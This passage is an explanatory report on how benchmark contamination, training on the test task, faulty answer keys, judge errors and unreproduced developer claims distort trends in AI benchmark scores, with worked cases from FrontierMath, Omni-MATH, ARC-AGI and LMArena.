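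They also tested OLMo-7B, a public model with about seven billion parameters. Partway through its training, they inserted every question from four benchmarks four times, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model was still about 2 points more accurate than before the leak on two of the benchmarks, but not measurably better on the other two.

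Forgetting seems to require new text. When the researchers kept training their small model on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped fading before it reached zero. Forgetting also takes more text in larger models. The curves for the OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters matched only when the researchers gave the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of their sizes.

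Forgetting could flatten a trend. Developers have moved towards training on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends (Meta reportedly used over ten times as much for Llama 3 70B), which gives models more time to forget material that leaked early in training. In the formula, m would fall over time, and so would the inflation. But Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies in pretraining, in models with up to about seven billion parameters. Post-training comes at the end, so a model has little time to forget anything that leaks there. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data, for example, were in a post-training dataset.

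### Training on the test task

The most direct evidence about change over time concerns a broader practice than contamination. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks in training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text or choosing the mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider this cheating, but they worry that some models have trained this way much more than others, which makes comparisons between models misleading.

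They compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates the effect of compute from the effect of date:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the compute used in pretraining, r is the accuracy from guessing, and c is the point on the log-compute scale at which accuracy starts to rise above r. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average advantage at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

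The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones. Afterwards the difference between the two groups was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant.

To check the explanation, the researchers compared older models with copies of the same models that had received the practice. The copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, close to the original gaps between old and new models. Giving both groups further practice again removed the difference.

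Leaked items could have produced some of the original advantage, so the researchers also varied the question format. In the multiple-choice format, a model sees all the options and picks one. In the cloze format, it isn't shown a list of options, and its answer is the one it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table gives the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points. None of the differences under 2 points was statistically significant.

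| Benchmark | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after identical practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Under 1 | 7 | Under 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Under 1 | 12 | Under 2 |
| HellaSwag | Under 2 | 11 | Under 1 |

ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain that lead, since these benchmarks don't normally use multiple choice. On MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers switched to the cloze format. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not clearly know more.

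This result partly supports the claim that the gains do not carry over. Skill at multiple choice helped on all three benchmarks, so it was more general than memorisation, but it did not help when the same knowledge was tested in another format. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so it makes sense to count the gain there as bias. GSM8K is a harder case, because a model that has practised hundreds of thousands of word problems may have become better at arithmetic reasoning, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

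### What the comparison means for trends

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much the newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute. Once all the models had been given the same practice, this improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. An estimate based on the original scores would have badly overstated how quickly developers were learning to use compute more efficiently.

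The effect on a trend plotted against dates is smaller, because developers have also been using more compute, and accuracy still rose steadily with compute after all the models had the same practice. The frontier score on MMLU rose by about 42 points from 2020 to 2024. If practice added 7 points, as it did in the comparison of open models, it would account for about a sixth of the rise. This estimate is rough because the sample left out the largest commercial models and some earlier models may already have had such practice.

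Fine-tuning might erase real differences between models. If newer models had learned more from better data, fine-tuning could have let the older ones catch up and hidden the improvement. Accuracy after tuning was still strongly related to compute, which suggests that tuning did not erase all differences, but this doesn't show that every real advantage survived. On MMLU, the researchers ruled out the simpler possibility that the tuning settings had held the newer models back. They gave those models the best of several settings and kept the older ones on the standard settings, and the newer models still had no significant lead.

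When the researchers divided the models by language instead of by date, those trained on both English and Chinese text led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This gap also disappeared after identical practice. The two divisions overlap, so part of the difference between years may reflect which groups were releasing models.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Emergence means that models perform no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve sharply. Forecasts based only on smaller models would miss these jumps. On MMLU, the older models began to beat chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less.

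The sharp bend also became closer to a straight line. A line through accuracy and the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before the practice and 95% afterwards. Much of the apparent jump on MMLU therefore occurred because models without enough practice could handle multiple-choice questions only above a certain amount of compute. The jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a continuous score, although earlier researchers had suggested that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.

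The same mechanism can create a false jump in a benchmark's history. If many developers add question-and-answer data in the same year, smaller models that had been guessing will suddenly score well on the test. That jump alone is poor evidence that the models learned the subject matter that year.

### Later tests of the same idea

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), each model trains on one randomly chosen example instead of the large practice sets, then practises by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions before the final evaluation. The model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had differed considerably but became much more alike after this process. This change with so little training material suggests that low scores can reflect unfamiliarity with a task rather than a lack of underlying ability. But the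 models practised on the same questions used to test them, so their final scores do not cleanly measure performance on new questions.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of open models after post-training. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that 98% of models should not exceed. They divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and checked the boundary fitted to each period against the models from the next. If developers had kept finding ways to inflate scores, more and more new models should have crossed the old boundary.

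On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the share of new models scoring below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is hard to reconcile with large, steadily growing inflation of top scores at fixed compute. It fits better with a one-time shift that was mostly over by mid-2024, when models trained on the test task were already common. This check would not detect inflation among mid-scoring models.

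In mathematics, by contrast, new models kept exceeding the earlier boundary on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better algorithms, but more intensive practice on competition problems would produce the same pattern. Most of the improvement was among models with high pretraining compute, but that doesn't settle the cause, since Bordt and colleagues found that larger models also learn more from a few leaked copies of test questions.

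To look for leaks more directly, Zhang and colleagues used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems became public in February 2025. A model released earlier could not have trained on the published problems. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older test:

logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γR

R is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. If the later models had memorised AIME problems, they should score higher on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers say they cannot rule out modest contamination.

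The test could also miss contamination that affects both benchmarks. If later models had also memorised more of MATH-500, the equation would predict higher AIME scores for them, and an inflated AIME score would look normal. A stronger comparison would use an older benchmark that had never been public.

### Comparing public and private tests

A truly private test has no leaked items, so its p is zero. Analysts can therefore estimate the effect of leaks on a trend by giving successive models a public test and an equally difficult private one. Suppose scores rise from 60% to 80% on the public test and from 55% to 70% on the private one. The gap has grown from 5 to 10 points, so 5 of the 20 points gained on the public test are inflation.

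A single comparison, such as one model's drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, measures only that model's gap. Measuring how the gap changes takes more data. If each gap has a standard error of about 2 points, as in that case, the change between two gaps has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so a 5-point increase in score inflation could easily go unnoticed.

Steep gains on private tests are strong evidence that leaked items don't explain most recent progress. Scores have risen quickly on FrontierMath and on METR's time horizon, both of which depend largely on unpublished tasks. But these gains don't prove that the public trend is accurate, because contamination could still make public scores rise faster than private ones.

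Training on the test task can raise both public and private scores, so the gap between them shows only the additional effect of leaks. To separate the effect of this training from other progress, researchers need a second comparison, either using the same questions in an unfamiliar format or testing all the models after the same preparation.

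## Faulty test items and the correction of past scores

A faulty item has a mistake in its answer key, scoring or wording that leads the grader to mark correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct. Some mistakes do both. One problem in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, asks for every pair of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists four pairs, but Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* that (9, 2) also works. The complete solution therefore does not match the key, and a model that gives only the four listed pairs gets full credit.

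### The effect on scores and slopes

The formula for leaked items also works for faulty ones. If a share e of the items is faulty, and a model solves a proportion a of the sound items and earns credit on a proportion g of the faulty ones, then

observed score = (1 − e)a + eg

If the faulty items would be as hard as the others once someone had repaired them, a is also the score on a fully corrected test, and

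bias = e(g − a)

Faulty items usually make scores too low, because models often get no credit on them. The shortfall grows as models improve.

In the simplest case, g is zero and the score is (1 − e)a, so a perfect system scores 1 − e and every gain shrinks by that factor. If 38% of the items are faulty, the highest possible score is 62%, so progress seems to stall well below 100%, and a true gain of 10 points shows up as 6.2. Relative growth doesn't change, since a score that doubles on the sound items also doubles on the whole test. The gain shrinks more on the logit scale, where a true rise from 80% to 95%, measured as a rise from 50% to 59%, appears only about a quarter as large.

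On multiple-choice tests, g, the rate at which a model gets credit on wrongly keyed questions, can fall as models improve. If the key to a four-option question is wrong, a model that guesses at random gets credit a quarter of the time, while a model that always picks the right answer never does. If a model's true accuracy is a and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, then g = (1 − a)/3. When a share e of the questions have wrong keys, the observed slope is then 1 − 4e/3 times the true one.

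In the best-known older case, MMLU, Gema and colleagues re-annotated 5,700 questions by hand to create MMLU-Redux. They estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) that about 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contained errors. If every error were a wrong answer key, the true rise in scores from 2020 to 2024 would be about 11.5 points a year instead of the measured 10.5. Errors of this size barely affect a four-year trend, but they matter for comparisons between models that all score around 90%.

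### How the error estimate for FrontierMath changed

FrontierMath had far more errors than its developers first thought. Epoch AI built the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve one of its problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contain the original problems, and Tier 4 is a smaller set at research level. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects. Software can check them, and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one correctly.

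When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. It described this error rate as comparable to that of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled images. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, wrongly applies that comparison to the much higher error rate that Epoch AI found later.

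Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7%. By then Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed 10% to be conservative. In the runs it had collected, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (57%) at least once, and it guessed that unlimited further runs would raise this to at most 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it allowed 10 points for errors, which left 20% of the problems probably out of reach for the models of the time.

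In May 2026, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a full human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of problems Epoch AI corrected and the number it removed.

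| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share corrected or removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42 |

These numbers undermine the earlier argument about which problems were out of reach. If 43% of the problems have errors, rather than 10%, errors could account for every problem that models have failed to solve. Epoch AI had also picked ten problems that no model had solved and given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all without success. GPT-5 would fail in this way whether the problems were beyond its ability or their answer keys were wrong.

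In Tiers 1 to 3, 57% of problems were sound, and models had solved the same share at least once by October 2025. If g were zero, this would mean that models had between them solved practically every sound problem. More likely, they had earned credit on some faulty ones. An ambiguous question, for example, may still lead a model to the answer its author intended. A count of faulty items is therefore only an upper limit on the number of items on which correct work earns no credit.

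### The same systems on both versions

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores were higher on version 2, and model rankings were similar. Both can be true because, under the formula, if faulty items never earn credit, they shrink every model's score by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

Scores for the same system on both versions allow a stricter check. In Tier 4, 62% of the problems in version 1 were sound, so dividing a system's old score by 0.62 estimates its score on a corrected test. The table compares these estimates with the reported scores.

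| System | Version 1 (%) | Estimate for version 2 (%) | Reported on version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.5 | 20 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4 | 57 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6 | 64 | 78.0 |
| AI co-mathematician | 47.9 | 77 | 75.6 |

The GPT-5 Pro comparison has the best sources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported six correct answers out of 48 on version 1. The new score comes from Epoch AI's data file, which the website LLM Reference reproduces under the same title. LLM Reference also lists the old GPT-5.5 Pro score, but doesn't name an evaluator. The old score for AI co-mathematician, an agent system from Google, comes from its developers' paper, *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Digital Applied supplies the remaining figures, mostly from a secondary leaderboard.

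The estimates are close for GPT-5 Pro and AI co-mathematician but about 15 points too low for the two GPT-5.5 models. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, since each score on version 2 has a standard error of about 7 points. But the corrections alone cannot explain the rise for GPT-5.5 Pro. Its scores correspond to 19 of 48 problems on version 1 and 32 of 41 on version 2. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so with 13 more correct answers, the model must have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had missed before.

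Different settings or chance could have contributed to the rise. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on version 1, but eight different problems across both runs. A rise between versions can therefore reflect random variation as well as the repairs. Epoch AI could separate the two by reporting each model's results on the unchanged problems alone.

The top two systems in the table also changed places, although only one problem now separates them. This is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that the rankings were similar. It also shows that ranking first means little on a test with 41 private problems.

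### Removing the version break from the Tier 4 trend

Ignoring the change of version gives a badly wrong picture of progress on Tier 4. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). AI co-mathematician had reached 48% by May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on version 2 around the start of September. The last column divides the version 1 scores by 0.62.

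| System and date | Version | Observed score (%) | Estimated score on sound problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system, July 2025 | 1 | about 5 | 8 |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 1 | 48 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

The observed scores rise by 4.3 points a month over the first ten months and by 12.4 points a month over the next four, so progress seems to have nearly tripled in speed. On the estimated scores, progress slows from about 7 points a month to about 5. Roughly 29 points of the final 50-point jump in observed scores come from the version break, and 20 come from the newer system's higher score. The score reported for AI co-mathematician on version 2 gives almost the same split, with 28 points from the break.

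The estimated slowdown is partly due to the percentage scale, since a system at 77% has little room to improve. In logits, the observed pace more than triples, from 0.29 to 0.94 a month, while the estimated pace rises from 0.37 to 0.61. Correcting for faulty items therefore removes much of the acceleration. Most of what remains depends on one answer. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem of 41, and if it had missed two, the later pace would have been 0.43.

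This calculation assumes that AI co-mathematician earned no credit on faulty problems. If three of its 23 correct answers had been on faulty problems, its estimated score would fall from 77% to 67%, and the version break would account for less of the jump. A model could earn such credit by memorising wrong answers from the key, and OpenAI has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. But the evidence on OpenAI's own models does not suggest that this access helped. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 withheld from OpenAI.

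The calculation also assumes that the repaired problems are as hard as the rest, and that the same share of problems was faulty in the private set as in the whole tier.

The largest difficulty is that the systems are of different kinds. AI co-mathematician, which runs several lines of investigation in parallel and reviews its own work, scored 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, scored only 19% by itself. Digital Applied notes that the 48% run was not subject to the computing limits that applied to other models. The rise in scores to May 2026 therefore reflects a more elaborate harness as well as better models, and dividing by 0.62 cannot remove the effect of the harness.

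### Regrading and re-running old models

Backcasting means re-running or recalculating old results under the current version of a benchmark. Evaluators can regrade stored answers if only the grader was wrong, but if the question itself was wrong, they have to run the models again because the stored answers were to a different question.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two faulty FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty grader, and regrading gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. The other had a faulty problem statement, which Epoch AI fixed before re-running the problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only two GPT-5.2 configurations solved the corrected problem.

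Re-running only the stronger models saves money, but it steepens the trend because only those models can gain from the repair. The effect here is small, since one problem is worth about 2 points and a model scoring below 10% would probably have failed it anyway. It would be larger if an evaluator repaired dozens of problems and re-ran only recent models.

Harness faults can also lower a model's score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems still failed to run after at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI counted them as wrong. The model scored 19%, and would have scored 20% without those problems. For a model that solved 90% of the problems it could attempt, the same three failures would lower the score by almost 6 points. A fault that made little difference to early scores can therefore matter more as models improve, even if it occurs no more often.

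In November 2025, Epoch AI also raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem by a factor of ten, because more and more models were reaching the old limit. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with the old limit and 29% in a run with the new one. Epoch AI re-ran only some recent, high-scoring models, so the record may still include weaker models' results under the old limit.

Websites that copy scores can undo this work. In October 2026, LLM Reference ranked GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh on Tier 4 because it listed the model's old score of 39.6% alongside version 2 scores. The model would have tied for seventh with the 78.0% that Digital Applied gives for version 2. A trend fitted to such a list would contain a false dip.

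### Errors by automatic judges

A grader can misjudge an answer even when the question is sound and the key is correct. Many mathematics benchmarks use a language model to judge whether a free-form answer is equivalent to the reference answer. Ballon and colleagues studied errors by such judges on Omni-MATH, where the best models scored around 85%.

To make Omni-MATH-2, a revised version of Omni-MATH, a mathematician first went through all 4,428 problem statements twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with an exact answer. The tagged problems required proofs or estimates, involved images, or had other defects such as containing their own solution. Omni-MATH-2 keeps all the problems, but evaluators can leave out the tagged ones.

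Reasonable answers had been marked down on several of the tagged problems. On 28 problems that were missing an image, GPT-5 said it did not have enough information. It was right each time, but the benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, marked 27 of these responses wrong, and a newer judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rules, but it received no credit.

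Another item asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem at a particular competition. GPT-5 could hardly have worked this out without the competition papers, yet it got credit for the right answer without being given them, which suggests that they may have been in its training data.

The researchers then ran five models on the 4,181 untagged problems and had both judges grade the same answers. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge as the judge. The choice of judge mattered most on hard problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter. But it scored Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher than GPT-5 mini did on the hardest quarter. Whether rankings stay similar after a correction, as they did on FrontierMath, therefore depends on whether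 the errors affect all models alike.

The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%, but most of the disagreements cancelled out, so its total scores were nearly the same. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and, after setting aside 14 with faulty problems or keys, found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Its error rate on all answers is far lower than this rate on disputed ones. The mathematicians did not examine disputed answers from the other four models on the untagged problems, so the evidence that Omni-Judge was also at fault in Gemini's case is indirect.

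A judge like Omni-Judge can flatten a trend because, as models solve harder problems, more of their correct answers take forms that the judge fails to recognise, such as a compact formula where the reference answer is a sum. The researchers did not systematically check Omni-MATH's reference answers, so Omni-MATH-2 still contains wrong ones that will lower scores.

### Corrections to other hard tests

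Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many fields, may have a high error rate in some subjects. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, reported in 2025 that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. If all these answers were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% on this part of the exam. But a conflict with a published paper does not prove that an answer is wrong, and the estimate does not cover the exam's other subjects.

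Corrections can also matter when scores are close to zero. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive environments that people can solve. The March 2026 version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score by a leading model of 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision reported 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. This rise of 0.13 percentage points is 0.30 on the logit scale, as large as a rise from 50% to 57.5%. A trend in logits that starts from such a low score is therefore very sensitive to small revisions.

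### Why errors come to light late

A weak model's failures say little about whether a test is sound, because the model fails most of the sound items too. If faulty items never earn credit, the probability that an item is faulty, given that a model failed it, is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items are faulty and models fail all of them. If a model solves 20% of the sound items, 12% of its failures are on faulty items, so reviewing its failures finds faulty items only slightly more often than reviewing items at random. If a model solves 90% of the sound items, 53% of its failures are on faulty ones.

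When several models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, that can also suggest a faulty test item. Several models answered 281718171540 to one of FrontierMath's public sample problems, and Epoch AI's grader marked it wrong. Independent mistakes would hardly ever produce the same twelve-digit number. Epoch AI eventually found that the problem statement contained an error and that the models had correctly solved the problem as written.

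Strong models can also help reviewers check the mathematics, which used to take a specialist many hours. For both reasons, corrections tend to come late in a benchmark's life. FrontierMath's error rate was estimated at 5–7%, then measured at 42% about nineteen months later, and the large correction came only when the best system was already solving nearly half of Tier 4. By then the faulty items had held down scores throughout the record, most of all for the strongest systems. Scores therefore typically flatten towards a false maximum, then jump when the corrected version appears.

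Late corrections can introduce their own bias. Reviewers who start from a model's failures will find items where correct answers are marked wrong, but rarely items where wrong answers are marked correct, because those look like successes. Repairs then raise scores more than they should. Reviewers who rely on a model for the new answers may also write its mistakes into the key. Human review reduces that risk, and Epoch AI completed a human review before it released version 2.

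Later results suggest that few Tier 4 problems in version 2 still reject correct answers. LLM Reference lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, and the changelog on Epoch AI's page, dated 17 November, showed no further corrections. The answers are so hard to guess that a model is very unlikely to match a wrong key by chance, though it could match one if it had seen the solutions or made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

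Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer benchmark that has no answer key. Models must write proofs for its 68 problems in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could still lead a model to prove a different statement from the intended one. Fifty of the translations came from an existing Google project, and Epoch AI had AI systems write the other 18. It is seeking further expert review because its own staff are not Lean specialists.

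## Scores and progress that others could not reproduce

A benchmark can have misleading scores even if its items are sound and unpublished. A developer may run a model with settings that nobody else can use, release a different model from the one it tested, or make a scoring mistake. Outsiders usually discover this when they try and fail to reproduce the score.

### Four tests called replication

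Researchers use the word replication for four different tests, and a much lower score means something different in each.

| What the second team tests | What a much lower score suggests |
|---|---|
| The same model in the same harness | The original score came from a lucky run, a marking error, an undisclosed setting or an invention |
| The same model in another harness | The score depends on the harness, and both figures may be correct |
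| The released model in place of the announced one | The announced score belongs to a different system and may be correct for that system |
| The same model on a newly written test of the same kind | The model had seen the old items, its developer had tuned it to them, or the new items are harder |

Only a repeat with the same model and harness can show directly that the original score was wrong. Outsiders can rarely run one because developers seldom publish their full harness. Some difference between runs is normal, since two runs on a hundred-item test can easily differ by several points by chance.

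### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it said the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath's problems, while no other model had solved more than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

OpenAI's December chart gave two figures for o3, and the lower one was close to Epoch AI's result. The higher figure, 25%, came from a setting that used much more computing power per problem, and it was the only one most people remembered.

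Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness, more computing power or different problems. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the two sets contained 180 and 290 problems. If the larger set includes the smaller one, different problems cannot be the whole explanation. A system that solves 25% of the 180 problems has solved 45, so it would score at least 15.5% on the 290.

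The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3, said every released version used less computing power than the one it tested, according to BusinessGhana. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, which might lead to different benchmark results. Epoch AI's test therefore differed from OpenAI's in the model, the computing budget, the problems and probably the harness, and it is impossible to tell from one score how much each contributed to the gap between their scores.

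OpenAI's access to the problems made people more suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch AI was still finalising that set, for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the solutions before it announced o3, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

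This access is a reason to be careful with any OpenAI score on FrontierMath, but it doesn't easily explain the gap. OpenAI also owned most of the problems in Epoch AI's test. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model should have done well on that test too, unless only the December version was trained on them.

Epoch AI did not need to amend its own results, because it had never included OpenAI's 25% among them. Our World in Data also bases its FrontierMath chart on Epoch AI's evaluations. Adding company announcements to such a series produces a very different history. In Epoch AI's tests, o3-mini scored 11% in early 2025, and Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% that April. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, scored 25% with the text limit that Epoch AI used at the time. These results show the best score more than doubling within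 a year, whereas a series that starts with the announced 25% appears flat for eight months.

An inflated early score exaggerates progress up to that date and hides progress afterwards, which can produce a false slowdown. Inflation that grows over time has the opposite effect.

### The preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The o3 results on ARC-AGI-1 are easier to interpret because the ARC Prize Foundation tested both the preview and the released model. In the benchmark's puzzles, a model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In December 2024, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that the preview scored 75.7% in a low-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

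OpenAI confirmed that the preview and the released model were different. It had tuned the released model for chat and products, added the ability to read images, and offered it with less computing power. It had also trained the preview on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but had not directly trained the released model on them. The preview's score was correct, but the public never got access to that model.

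ARC Prize also tested the released model at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before the runs failed or timed out. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. Depending on the 63 missing answers, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because models were more often right on the puzzles they answered quickly, so the 82% was probably too high.

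The foundation kept the preview's scores and added a note to the December post explaining that OpenAI had since released a different model. It also kept the "preview" label on its leaderboard while the price was uncertain, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports.

Analysts can use the o3 preview in a trend showing what a laboratory could achieve with a very large budget, and the released o3 in a trend showing what customers could use. If a frontier series includes both, the preview's 76% keeps the released model's 53% from appearing, and readers cannot tell that the best available system scored more than 20 points below the line.

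### Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B is one of the few cases in which a developer later found an error in its own scoring. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, presented it as the world's best open model. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to check and correct its own reasoning. Shumer reported scores of 99.2% on GSM8K and 79.7% on MATH.

The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the published model and found that it scored lower on MMLU than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload and gave testers access to a private version. Artificial Analysis got better results from this version, though not as good as Shumer's, and could not verify which model it was testing. Some users suspected that the service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

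Shumer apologised for moving too fast. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a review with the evaluation code. He denied that the service had used Claude, but reported a bug in the marking code. Without the bug, the MATH score fell to about 70% and the GSM8K score to about 95%. His new scores on the other tests were close to the originals, so his MMLU result still differed greatly from Artificial Analysis's.

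The GSM8K error would keep distorting a frontier series, because later models can exceed 99.2% by at most 0.8 points. An analyst who accepted the claim would therefore record the end of progress on that test in September 2024.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena ranks models by popular vote. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, with

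probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's, leaving ties aside. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta said in the announcement that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it.

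LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules for developers. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

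Singh, Nan and colleagues then argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test several variants and publish only the best result, which inflates the rating even if every vote is honest. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will, by chance, be about 20 points too high on average.

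LMArena objected that real variants differ in quality, so a developer that publishes the top-scoring one is partly choosing a better model. It also said that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked. Both sides are partly right, because the top-scoring variant is usually both better and luckier than average. Votes cast after the release can gradually correct for the luck, provided the developer releases that same variant.

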